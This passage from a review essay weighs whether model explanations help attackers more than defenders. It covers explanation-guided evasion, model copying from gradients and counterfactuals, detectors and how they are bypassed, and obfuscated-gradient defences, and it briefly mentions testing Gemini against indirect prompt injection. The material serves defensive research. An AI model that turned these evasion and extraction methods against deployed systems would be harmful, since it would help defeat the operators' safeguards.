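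| Model | Accuracy before the attack | After the plain attack | After the guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour, neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Program behaviour, logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Program behaviour, random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Program behaviour, decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Program behaviour, extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 0% |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 97.3% | 56.1% | 27.2% |
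| EMBER, neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Digits, neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

Guidance lowered accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points on average, but the effect ranged from 0.4 points on one EMBER model to 28.9 on the other. Amich and Eshete suggest that the yes-or-no features made complete evasion easy, because an attacker who picks the right feature only has to switch it once.

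The guidance was far from perfect. On the digits, 43% of the changes in the guided attack still favoured the correct label according to SHAP, compared with 49% in the plain attack. The plain attacks were also weak, because Amich and Eshete chose them partly for convenience. An attacker already using a strong method would probably gain less from the explanation. Amich and Eshete also changed lists of features rather than building working malware.

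The experiment supports the claim that explanations contain usable information. But the attackers ran LIME and SHAP themselves, which is evidence against the claim that attackers need the operator's explanations. The results don't include the number of queries this took, so they can't show how many the operator's explanations would have saved.

Other security researchers have used explanations to choose what to attack. Demetrio and colleagues used an attribution method to find a few bytes in a program's header that were enough to evade a detector, according to a 2022 survey by Nadeem and colleagues, also called *SoK*. Severi and colleagues used SHAP to plan a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants by tampering with training data. In a direct comparison, their attack succeeded up to three times as often as one that chose features without explanations. That is a large gain, but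 the attacker must be able to influence the training data, which someone who only submits inputs cannot do.

Attacks that falsify explanations are not evidence on this question. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, reviewed more than 70 publications and found that most such attacks assume knowledge of the model's architecture and weights, which an outsider does not have.

### Copying a model from its explanations

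Explanations can also help an attacker copy the whole model and then use the copy as the surrogate in a transfer attack. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measures how much gradient explanations speed up the copying.

For a one-layer model trained on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, one query that returned the prediction and its gradient was enough to identify the weights, while predictions alone took 784 queries. This matches the 10,000-feature example on a smaller scale. For one kind of model, it also answers the question about stealing that Sokol and Flach raised a year later.

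Milli and colleagues also proved that an attacker can use gradients to recover a network with one hidden layer of h units, where each unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, so its gradient changes only when the input crosses from one region to another. At most crossings a single unit switches on or off, and the change in the gradient reveals that unit's weights, apart from their sign. A few more queries determine the signs. Recovering the whole network takes a number of gradient queries that grows roughly as h log h, regardless of how many features the input has. An attacker who has to estimate the gradients from predictions needs about as many times more queries as there are features.

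For networks that the proof does not cover, they trained one copy to match the target's predictions and another to match both its predictions and its gradients. A small convolutional network for digits needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the same type of network needed 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 prediction queries. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. That is far less than the simple theory would suggest, since the gradient for a CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, one for each number in the photograph.

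The value of gradients also depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker who queried with random noise instead of real digits got a copy with 84% accuracy from 10 gradients, but only 71% from 10,000 predictions. The gradients almost made up for the lack of suitable data, but they helped very little when the attacker tried to copy a VGG11 network with a ResNet-18.

Networks have grown a great deal since 2018, so the exact savings are now mainly of historical interest. Oksuz and colleagues' survey covers several later comparisons:

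- An attack called MEGEX, which starts without any data, reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries when it could see gradients. The comparison method without explanations took 20 million.
- DTMEA used the same training design with and without explanations. They improved the copy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and by 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.
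- EGSteal copied models that classify graphs. On one dataset, explanations raised the copy's agreement with the target by 11.59 points, although the gain varied between models and explanation methods.

Attackers get stronger results from counterfactuals on tables of meaningful features. With 1,000 queries, Aïvodji and colleagues built copies that agreed with a model of people's incomes about 93% of the time. Offering several different counterfactuals for each person, which would give honest users more choice, made copying even easier. More recently, Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to recover decision trees and random forests exactly, often with orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method.

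Attributions have a more mixed record. The AUTOLYCUS attack used LIME and SHAP to choose its next query, and made a close copy of a medical logistic regression model in 100 queries. Scores for individual image pixels were not informative enough to guide the attack.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) considers an attacker who receives exact rules instead of attribution scores. If a rule gives $5,000 as the upper limit for a feature, the attacker can set that feature to $5,001 in the next query. LIME's weights help the attacker rank features, but they come from an approximation of the model. A faithful rule has no weights, though the attacker can still count which features appear most often in past explanations. The rule also gives a precise threshold, which helps an attacker evade or copy the model.

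All these copying experiments are indirect evidence about evasion. A copy can agree with the target on nearly all ordinary inputs, yet its decision boundary can still be wrong near the point where the attacker wants to cross it. To measure how much explanations help evasion, researchers would have to build adversarial examples on copies made with and without explanations, then compare how many from each group fool the target.

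### Which uses of explanations carry over to evasion

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies. Thirteen concern copying models, nine detecting whether a record was in the training data, and four reconstructing private data, with one study counted twice. They found that explanations play six roles for attackers. Their survey deliberately excludes ordinary adversarial examples, so the table's last column, on evasion, is an inference rather than one of their findings.

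| Role | What the attacker does with the explanation | Use for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient oracle | Reads off how each feature affects the output | Direct: gives the sign of every change |
| Boundary localisation | Uses a counterfactual to find a point just across the decision boundary | Direct, if the correct label stays the same |
| Query guidance | Decides which features to vary next | Direct: Amich and Eshete's attackers did this |
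| Surrogate supervision | Trains a copy to reproduce the explanations as well as the predictions | Indirect: depends on whether attacks transfer from the copy |
| Membership statistic | Infers from a pattern in the explanation that a record was in the training data | None in itself |
| Inverse representation | Reconstructs the private input that the explanation describes | Little, unless the recovered record is one worth imitating |

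So three of the roles carry over directly, and a fourth carries over through transfer. Results about privacy alone are little evidence about evasion. For instance, Shokri and colleagues could detect training records from the variance of an explanation's scores, but knowing that a photograph was in the training data doesn't show anyone how to alter it to fool the model.

Even within privacy research, more detailed explanations aren't always more dangerous. MEGEX worked well with processed gradients on simple images but less well on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on whether an explanation preserves the particular information an attack needs. An evader usually needs the sign of a feature's effect or the position of a threshold. An explanation could show an analyst which parts of an input influenced the model's output without revealing either precisely.

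### How attackers obtain explanations

Oksuz and colleagues also list five ways attackers get explanations. In the simplest, the attacker submits an input and the service returns an explanation with its decision, as a bank might do for applicants on its website.

Attackers can also obtain an explanation that the operator gave to someone else. The recipient may share it, or the attacker may intercept or steal it. Luo and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They submitted their own inputs to learn how the features related to the Shapley scores, then used another customer's explanation to reconstruct that customer's features. An analyst's report on a blocked program could similarly help the program's author, even if the operator gives the public no explanations.

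A third group of attackers has privileged access to the training process or debugging tools. These insiders can often inspect the model itself, so the operator may gain little by hiding explanations from them.

Some operators publish a simplified model to explain how the original works overall. Anyone who has downloaded it can study it without querying the operator, and the operator can't take it back. Naretto and colleagues found that such a model can leak more about its training data than the original does. For evasion, the bigger concern is probably that any attacker can use it as a surrogate for developing attacks on the original. How well those attacks transfer depends on how closely the simplified model follows the original.

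Attackers receive the operator's explanation when a public service explains its decisions. They usually don't when only in-house analysts see it, unless reports leak. But withholding the official explanation may not matter much when attackers can derive their own from the target's ordinary predictions or from a surrogate model.

### When attackers can explain the model themselves

LIME and the versions of SHAP that work on any model need only the model's outputs for a series of altered inputs. Attackers who can see the same scores as the explanation tool could therefore produce such an explanation themselves with enough queries. Getting it from the operator saves them many of those queries because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, a single request for an explanation may trigger many evaluations of the model on the operator's side.

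A gradient that the operator computes from the model's internals saves attackers more queries. They can estimate it from scores, but this takes more queries as the number of features grows, as the 10,000-feature example shows. How much an explanation can save depends on how many queries the attack would otherwise need. NIST gives fewer than 1,000 as typical, so the saving would typically be below 1,000 queries, which might take an attacker with a script and no query limit a few minutes.

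Surrogate models further weaken the case for withholding explanations, because an attacker who has one can compute its gradients and counterfactuals without asking the operator for anything. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes attackers who build surrogates from predictions alone, using the answers to each round of queries to choose more informative queries for the next. Researchers have copied object-detection and path-planning models for self-driving cars in this way, and the copies can help someone design misleading changes to traffic signs.

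Explanations that attackers derive themselves aren't always as good as official ones, though. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Yan and colleagues that tried both in a copying attack. The attackers' own explanations gave them only part of the advantage that the official ones did. The rest may be what the official explanations added for those attackers, at least for that task.

The premise that attackers can't get the information as easily elsewhere is strongest when the operator restricts queries, for example by returning only labels, charging for each query, or watching for accounts that send too many. Explanations undermine this monitoring in particular, so it may fail to stop an attacker it would otherwise have stopped. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attack that uses counterfactuals to copy a model can need so few queries that it resembles normal use, and that attackers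 can spread the queries over several accounts.

Explanations give attackers almost nothing extra when a model's weights are public. They also add little when a similar model is public or when attackers can query the target freely and see its scores. Simple models are the easiest to copy from a few explanations, but they are also the easiest to copy without any. For example, a linear model with five features can be copied with six score queries.

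### Weighing the added harm against the benefit

A large gain for attackers doesn't by itself justify withholding explanations. Suppose that a malware detector faces 10,000 attempted attacks a year, and that its explanations raise the attackers' success rate by 13.4 percentage points, the average in Amich and Eshete's experiment. Then 1,340 more attacks would succeed. If nine out of ten attackers never see the explanations or can already make their own, only 134 of those attacks are due to publishing the explanations. If an engineer can get the explanations only through publication, and they enable her to fix a fault that would have let through 500 attacks, publishing them does more good than harm.

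These numbers are invented except for Amich and Eshete's 13.4, which comes from a laboratory comparison with a weak attack. To replace them, an operator would need to know how many real attackers read explanations, how often those attackers succeed with and without them, and how much harm each success does, and would have to estimate what honest recipients lose without explanations. Harm has to be included because an evasion rate counts one delivered spam message the same as an attack that disables a hospital's computers.

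The harm also depends on how long an explanation stays useful to attackers. That may be a week, if an engineer then retrains the model, or years, if nobody repairs it. An experiment that stops after one round of attacks can't measure this difference.

A spam filter would be a fairly safe place to collect better evidence. The operator could show explanations to a random half of the senders whose messages the filter blocks. It could then compare how often senders in each half later get the same spam delivered, and how quickly honest senders in each half correct their messages. The comparison would probably understate the attackers' gain, because a spammer with accounts in both halves could use the explanations shown to one account to get spam delivered from the other.

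## The case for revealing: what defenders gain from explanations

The argument for revealing is that defenders need to know why an input fooled the model. Otherwise an operator may not notice the attack, an analyst may be unable to tell a real attack from a false alarm, and an engineer may not know what to repair.

The last section measured an attacker's gain by comparing the same attack with and without the explanation, and the same comparison works for defenders. If a detector that uses explanations catches 95% of attacks and one that doesn't catches 94%, the explanations add very little. Only the operator needs to see the explanations a detector uses, so the detector's success is a reason to compute them but not to publish them.

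### How a detector compares attributions

In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built a detector based on the theory of non-robust features. An attacker with a small perturbation budget can't change a robust feature, such as the wheels of a car, very much, so the attack has to work mainly through non-robust ones. If that is right, the attributions for the wrong label should show an odd mixture of features, even when the picture looks normal.

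Fidel and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer instead of for pixels, because those neurons represent higher-level features. An invented example with three neurons shows why this could work. Suppose the network computes its score for "cat" by multiplying each neuron's activation by a weight and adding the results, and that every neuron's average activation is 0.5. For a weighted sum like this, a neuron's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its activation and the average.

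| Neuron | Weight | Activation, real cat | Attribution, real cat | Activation, attacked car | Attribution, attacked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Wheels | −2 | 0.0 | +1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Faint texture | 2 | 0.75 | +0.5 | 2.75 | +4.5 |
| Total | | | +2.5 | | +2.5 |

Defenders can detect the attack from the attributions but not from the score, because both pictures get the same score for "cat". In the attacked car, only the texture supports that label, while the fur and wheels count against it.

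The real detector worked in four steps:

1. Fidel and colleagues attacked the classifier with many standard methods and settings, and collected the successful adversarial examples along with normal pictures.
2. For each picture, they computed a SHAP value for every neuron and every class. Their classifier for the CIFAR-10 photographs had 64 neurons in the relevant layer and 10 classes, which made a "signature" of 640 numbers.
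3. They trained a second, small neural network to tell the signatures of normal pictures from those of adversarial ones.
4. For a new picture, the system computes the signature and the second network gives a verdict.

In one of their examples, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. The signatures of normal cars had about five distinctive rows. The attacked car's signature kept two of them and also showed part of a pattern common in cat signatures. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two surviving rows belong to robust features of cars, though they call this speculation.

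On 9,339 normal and 7,995 adversarial pictures from CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUC of 0.966. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial picture gets a more suspicious score than a random normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. On handwritten digits, the detector reached 0.967. Results were similar, at 0.965 and 0.973, for kinds of attack not used in its training.

These strong results don't show that a detector needs explanations. Fidel and colleagues' table of earlier work includes a detector by Roth and colleagues that measures how the model's raw scores vary when the input changes slightly. It caught 99.1% of attacks made with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that takes many small steps along the gradient, with false alarms on 0.2% of normal pictures. It caught 91.6% of attacks made with Carlini and Wagner's method, with 4.8% false alarms. Roth and colleagues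 tried fewer kinds of attack, so the comparison is rough.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in this experiment targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack has to fool the detector as well. In the three-neuron example, the attacker would look for a change that also raises "fur" and lowers "wheels", so that the attributions look more like a real cat's. That may be impossible within the perturbation budget if those features are robust, but only an adaptive attack can test this.

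Fidel and colleagues left such a test to future work. They said it wouldn't be trivial because computing SHAP values isn't differentiable, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, since an attacker could approximate the SHAP computation with a differentiable function. Fidel and colleagues also acknowledged that attackers were still ahead, citing a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods.

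Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a detector of attacks on face recognition, fared worse. AmI first finds the neurons that respond to features people understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then copies the network, strengthening those neurons and weakening the others, as *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes. If the original and the copy identify a face differently, AmI reports an attack, because the original must have relied on something other than recognisable features.

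AmI appeared in 2018 as a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) showed that it is not. For untargeted attacks, where any wrong identity will do, Carlini reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% using ordinary attacks that took no account of AmI. AmI flags an input only when its two networks disagree, so it misses any adversarial example that gets the same wrong answer from both.

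*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) objects that Carlini counted only the attacks AmI missed, and not its false alarms. This objection is reasonable, since a detector can avoid missing attacks by rejecting every photograph. The paper also reports that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and still works against Carlini's attack when they are changed. But that result is a weak defence of AmI, because an operator has to choose the settings before knowing which attack will come, and an attacker who learns the new settings can design an attack for them.

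In a later survey also called *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) expect that attackers who know the weaknesses of explanations might easily evade explanation-based detectors. They also think explanations could contribute significantly to detection if attackers couldn't manipulate them. The 2026 attack on time-series models at the end of this section supports their expectation about evasion, at least for attackers with full access to the model.

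### Judging an alarm

Even a good detector leaves a lot of work for people when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 pictures are adversarial, and a detector catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the normal pictures. It raises about 510 alarms, about 500 of them false. An analyst has to separate the real attacks from the false alarms, and she may do it better if she can see what each decision was based on.

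How much an explanation helps an analyst depends on what she can already tell from the picture. Anyone who sees a panda labelled "gibbon" knows the label is wrong without a heat map. An explanation is more useful when the correct answer is hard to see, as in many medical images, but the analyst is also easier to mislead in those cases.

Vadillo and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit a person's uncertainty even without explanations. A doctor may misread a scan that the model classifies correctly. If the attacker alters the scan so that the model's output matches the doctor's mistake, the patient loses a correct second opinion.

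Explanations create a further opportunity, because the attacker can use them to convince an expert that a wrong output is right. One way is to make the explanation fit the wrong label. Another is to make it ambiguous, so that it fits both the wrong label and the right one. Vadillo and colleagues work out what the attacker needs in different situations:

| Person supervising the model | What the attacker's explanation has to do |
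|---|---|
| Nobody who can act in time, as with self-driving cars or bulk content filtering | Nothing, because only the output matters |
| A person with no expertise | Almost anything will pass |
| A person with some expertise | Fit the wrong label, or the features this person can recognise, such as the dark spots in a picture of a skin lesion |
| An expert | Be ambiguous, for example by highlighting a second object that really is in the picture |

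Explanations should be most reliable as a safeguard when an expert has time to study them and the input isn't ambiguous, but that expert probably needs them least. Heat maps are especially easy to misuse because they show which parts of an input affected the model's output but not why. An analyst has to infer the reason herself, and may choose one that supports the wrong label.

Vadillo and colleagues describe possible attacks but didn't test them on people, so their table doesn't show how often experts would be fooled. The 205-person study of reframed explanations somewhat supports the worry about persuasion, but it concerned advice from a language model, not altered inputs. Gu and Tresp found that ordinary saliency maps look the same before and after an attack, which is a reason to doubt that analysts would gain much from them.

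Whether explanations help analysts overall depends on what share of attackers shape the explanations to persuade them. In a hypothetical example, an analyst without explanations rejects 60 out of 100 wrong outputs. With explanations, she rejects 80 if the attacker ignored the explanation and 40 if the attacker shaped it to persuade her. Explanations then help as long as fewer than half of the attacks are of the persuasive kind. A study that measured the real numbers would have to include both kinds of attack and count how often analysts reject correct outputs.

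### Repairing the model

An engineer who knows that a certain input fools the model can add it to the training data with the correct label. Adversarial training automates this by attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the right answers. In symbols, it looks for the model parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ:  average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the change δ within the perturbation budget that increases the model's loss the most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to withstand it. Nobody has to read an explanation for this to work, so the defender gains only what explanations add to the procedure.

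Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, added them by training image classifiers to minimise a sum of four terms:

L = L(class) + 0.5 · L(adv) + L(guide) + L(mix)

- L(class) is the ordinary classification error.
- L(adv) compares each picture with an attacked copy. It penalises differences between the model's outputs for the two and, with a smaller weight, differences between their Grad-CAM heat maps.
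- L(guide) penalises a heat map that differs from a guide map, which shows where the model should be looking.
- L(mix) blends pairs of pictures from the same class and penalises wrong labels, heat maps that don't blend in the same way, and heat maps that highlight too much.

People can draw guide maps by hand, but this is expensive, so Chen and colleagues used a greyscale copy of each photograph. The copy preserves outlines and contrast, but it also marks bright areas as important, which would presumably give the wrong guidance for a black dog on a pale floor. Better guides, made by hand, raised accuracy from 46.59% to 56.80% for a network trained on one collection and tested on unattacked pictures from another.

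They tested the method on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras at different locations, using a 10-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.02. The table gives the accuracy on the attacked photographs.

| Photographs | Ordinary training | Best of the competing methods | Full method | Full method without L(guide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 77.43% | 98.23% | 97.34% |
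| LabelMe | 4.24% | 7.31% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 12.38% | 52.19% | 55.23% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 15.55% | 45.18% | 47.59% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 41.93% | 54.52% | 54.33% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.42% | 48.34% | 49.60% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 3.83% | 42.40% | 42.82% |
| Location 100 | 12.13% | 24.01% | 55.27% | 62.40% |

Chen and colleagues report a 37% improvement, with 16% more training time and about the same accuracy on normal pictures. The advantage shrank under stronger attacks. On the wildlife photographs, the method's accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% at the largest attack budgets, while most competing methods were close to zero.

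The explanations probably contributed little to this. None of the six competing methods was standard adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of training on attacks. The last column comes closer. Dropping the guide maps left the model at least as robust on six of the eight sets and raised the average accuracy under attack from 56.5% to 58.1%. Dropping L(adv) instead cut accuracy to 11.32% on LabelMe and 4.35% on Location 46. However, the version without guide maps still used explanations, because L(adv) kept the heat maps stable. To learn what explanations add, one would also have to remove the part of L(adv) that does this.

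The guide maps did improve some of the explanations. On Location 46, hiding the parts of a picture that the heat map highlighted lowered the model's confidence in the right label by 58.44 points, compared with 37.73 for the version trained without guides. The highlighted parts therefore mattered more to the guided model's decision. Chen and colleagues recommend the full method for uses such as medical imaging, where people have to check the model's reasons. They accept that adversarial training without guide maps may be reasonable where nobody needs the explanations.

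The strongest argument for showing explanations to engineers comes from faults that adversarial training can't find by itself. Adversarial training can use an altered input only if its correct answer is known to be unchanged. For a photograph, a small enough limit on the perturbation ensures this. But no distance measure could have established that hiding a savings account doesn't make a loan applicant more creditworthy. A person who read Sokol and Flach's counterfactual could see the mistake, and an engineer could then correct the data or the model and check that the fault was gone.

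### The stability dilemma

All three uses are easier if attackers can't manipulate the explanation. A natural way to ensure this is to require that a small change to the input never changes the explanation much. Noppel and Wressnegger show that this requirement stops some attackers and helps others. They classify attacks by what the attacker does to the prediction and to the explanation:

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
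|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | Changes it | Ignores it |
| Explanation-preserving | Changes it | Keeps it as it was |
| Prediction-preserving | Keeps it as it was | Changes it |
| Dual | Changes it | Changes it |

(Keeping both as they were would not be an attack.)

Let E(x) be the explanation for input x, and let D measure the distance between two explanations. A defender might want either of these rules, where t is larger than s:

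- Stability: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then D(E(x), E(x′)) ≤ s.
- Change at a flip: if the model gives x and x′ different labels, then D(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ t.

Suppose a model correctly labels a heart trace x as normal. An attacker alters the trace slightly, within the perturbation budget, and the model wrongly labels the new trace x′ as abnormal. The explanation divides 100 points among three parts of the heartbeat, and for x it gives them 70, 20 and 10. We measure the distance between two explanations by adding up the absolute differences in points for each part. Let s be 20 and t be 100.

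| Rule | An explanation of x′ that it allows | Distance from E(x) | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 65, 25, 10 | 10 | An explanation-preserving attacker, because the label is wrong but the explanation looks as it did before |
| Change at a flip | 10, 20, 70 | 120 | A dual attacker, because the label is wrong and the explanation sends the doctor to a different part of the heartbeat |

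No explanation of x′ can satisfy both rules, because its distance from E(x) can't be both at most 20 and at least 100. The defender could require stability only when the two inputs get the same label, which is enough against a prediction-preserving attacker, who never changes the label. But the labels differ here, so the weaker rule doesn't apply to this pair and doesn't constrain the explanation-preserving attacker or the dual attacker.

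A stable explanation can hide an attack. In the extreme case of a linear model, the gradient is the same on both sides of the decision boundary, so an explanation that reports the gradient of the score is perfectly stable and cannot show that the label has flipped. The same happens in many neural networks wherever a decision boundary runs through one of their linear regions.

The two dangers are not equally serious. The rule that explanations must change when the prediction flips helps a dual attacker who wants the explanation to be as different as possible, but it doesn't let an attacker choose a particular false explanation. A scrambled explanation may also alert the defender, whereas an unchanged one gives no warning. The rule therefore seems the better one for noticing attacks, but it is less attractive for judging them because an analyst can't do much with a scrambled explanation.

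Either rule is also hard to use as an alarm in practice, because the operator usually has only x′ and no original to compare it with. The best substitute is to compare the explanation with typical ones for the same label, as Fidel and colleagues' detector does. A change of explanation is not suspicious in itself because, as Noppel and Wressnegger note, "why is this a cat?" and "why is this a dog?" are different questions and should get different answers.

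Chen and colleagues' training method favours stability by teaching the model to give an attacked picture the same heat map as the original. This helps when the model also gets the label right. But on Location 46, the trained model still mislabelled 57.6% of attacked pictures. In those cases, the training has pushed the heat map towards the one an analyst would expect to see without an attack.

### Wrong predictions with normal-looking explanations

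The danger from explanation-preserving attacks is more than theoretical. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, tested it on models that classify series of measurements, such as heart traces and data from motion sensors. They had in mind auditors who treat a shift in the explanation as a warning and trust a prediction when its explanation stays the same. ("Dual-target" in their title means that the attack controls both the prediction and the explanation. In Noppel and Wressnegger's terms, the attack is explanation-preserving when its target is the original explanation.)

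An ordinary attack slightly changes almost every measurement in a time series. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one step of such an attack spreads the attribution over the whole series, and that the amount outside the expected region grows with the length of the series. This could reveal the attack, because a plausible explanation usually highlights one short stretch. Their attack therefore concentrates its changes in a few connected stretches and searches for ones that produce both the wrong label and the expected explanation.

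They compared it with PGD on six datasets and three explanation methods, and the table shows the results for one of these methods, TimeX++. The success rate is the share of series that the model gave the wrong label the attacker wanted. The match, from 0 to 1, measures how well the explanation picks out the expected region. For the first four datasets, this is the region that determines the correct label. For PAM and Epilepsy, it is the top 10% of the explanation before the attack.

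| Dataset | Success, PGD | Success, new attack | Match, PGD | Match, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (artificial) | 84.6% | 84.8% | 0.258 | 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV (artificial) | 50.2% | 56.8% | 0.465 | 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV (artificial) | 74.5% | 78.9% | 0.484 | 0.661 |
| ECG (heart traces) | 94.6% | 95.1% | 0.639 | 0.713 |
| PAM (physical activity) | 59.7% | 61.4% | 0.696 | 0.876 |
| Epilepsy (brain activity) | 19.1% | 19.9% | 0.658 | 0.912 |

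The new attack fooled the models at least as often as PGD did and always left the explanation closer to what an auditor would expect. The clearest case is LowVar, where an auditor might well have noticed PGD, but the new attack brought the match back up to 0.845. Wang and colleagues measured a lower match, 0.786, after adding random noise, which changed the label to the attacker's choice only 1.4% of the time.

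The heart traces pose a different problem for auditors. The explanation's match with the right region was 0.636 after random noise and 0.639 after PGD, so by this measure an ordinary attack made the explanation look no worse than harmless noise did. The attacker hardly needed a special method to pass a check of whether the explanation highlights the right region. An auditor who compared explanations in more detail might still have seen a difference.

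The other explanation methods were vulnerable too, though to different degrees. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. On SeqComb-MV, its match with the expected region was only 0.334 after the new attack, compared with 0.183 after PGD. A match this poor might still make an auditor suspicious, but the match was also low after random noise, at 0.174.

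The study showed that explanations stayed close to a reference, but it had no human participants, so it did not test whether doctors would accept them. The attacker could change each measurement by up to 10% of the gap between the series' highest and lowest values, which a doctor might notice in a heart trace. On the epilepsy data, about four out of five attacks failed to produce the wrong label.

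Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method, including their gradients. The attack therefore doesn't apply directly to sampling methods such as LIME. They suggest that an attacker could target those methods using a surrogate or repeated queries. They describe their tests on unseen targets as preliminary.

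## Whether secrecy about a weakness adds security

Security researchers often assume, as Wang and colleagues did, that the attacker knows how the system works. The assumption goes back to the 19th-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Kerckhoffs's principle holds that an encryption system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers dismiss relying on the enemy's ignorance of the design as "security through obscurity".

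Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies only partly to machine learning, because a model's weakness differs from both a design and a key. If the principle applied fully, an operator would gain no lasting security by withholding the reason an input fools the model.

### A secret that nobody can replace

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to defences against adversarial examples. They tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may still keep a small secret if they can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

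An encryption key meets both conditions, since its owner can generate a new one in seconds. New random numbers drawn by a model for each input also meet them, even if attackers know the distribution. A fixed random vector that the model adds to every output does not meet both, because an attacker can work it out by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A model's weakness makes a poor secret because it is hard to replace and attackers may discover it themselves. An engineer can't swap it for another secret and has to repair it, usually by retraining the model. The new model may have the same weakness because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Attackers may also find the weakness by querying the model or using a surrogate. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed giving the classifier a secret block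 that works more like a key. The attacker can't access this block directly, but may know the architecture and training data and see the classifier's outputs.

The principle is most useful as a rule for testing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies it to a language model by testing defences with attacks designed around them. (An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads.) Operators should test this way to find out, before attackers do, whether a defence works only against people who don't know about it.

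But the principle doesn't require the operator to publish every weakness. Publishing the design of a sound encryption system does little harm because the key still protects the messages. A model with an unrepaired weakness has no equivalent protection, so publishing the weakness may help attackers immediately.

Secrecy can delay attacks while a model's operator repairs a weakness. Suppose attackers would need 30 days to find the weakness on their own, and the operator's engineers need 90 days to repair it. Attackers can exploit it for 90 days if the operator publishes it at once, but for only 60 if she keeps it secret. If publication brings in outside researchers who help finish the repair in 50 days, publishing is better, because attackers then have 50 days instead of 60. If the engineers can repair it in 20 days without help, secrecy prevents the attacks. If nobody can repair it, secrecy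 only delays the attacks by 30 days.

### Why hiding gradients failed

Many attacks follow the model's gradient to decide how to change an input, so researchers have tried to hide that direction by making the gradient useless. This defence seems to stop those attacks.

Rounding a model's input can hide its gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a model takes a single pixel, rounds its value to the nearest tenth, and doubles the result to get a score. At 0.42 the score is 0.8, and moving the pixel to 0.43 doesn't change it, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. But at 0.46 the score is 1.0, and an attacker who ignores the rounding will still see that a higher value raises the score.

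Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three ways in which defences had hidden gradients, and a way around each:

- Some used steps without a useful gradient, like the rounding above. The attackers replaced the gradient of such a step with that of a smooth approximation.
- Some changed the input or the network at random, so that each gradient was different. The attackers averaged over many random draws.
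- Some passed the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables, for which the gradient behaved normally.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of them completely, leaving 0% to 9% accuracy, and one partly. That one kept 55% accuracy, but on handwritten digits, which are easier to defend. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training and left their gradients usable. The better of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

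Even a legitimate secret doesn't help if an attack can succeed without it, as the random defences show. A fresh random draw is a legitimate secret by Carlini and colleagues' standard, but the attackers succeeded without learning the draws because a change that works on average across them works often enough.

Later tests have given similar results. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

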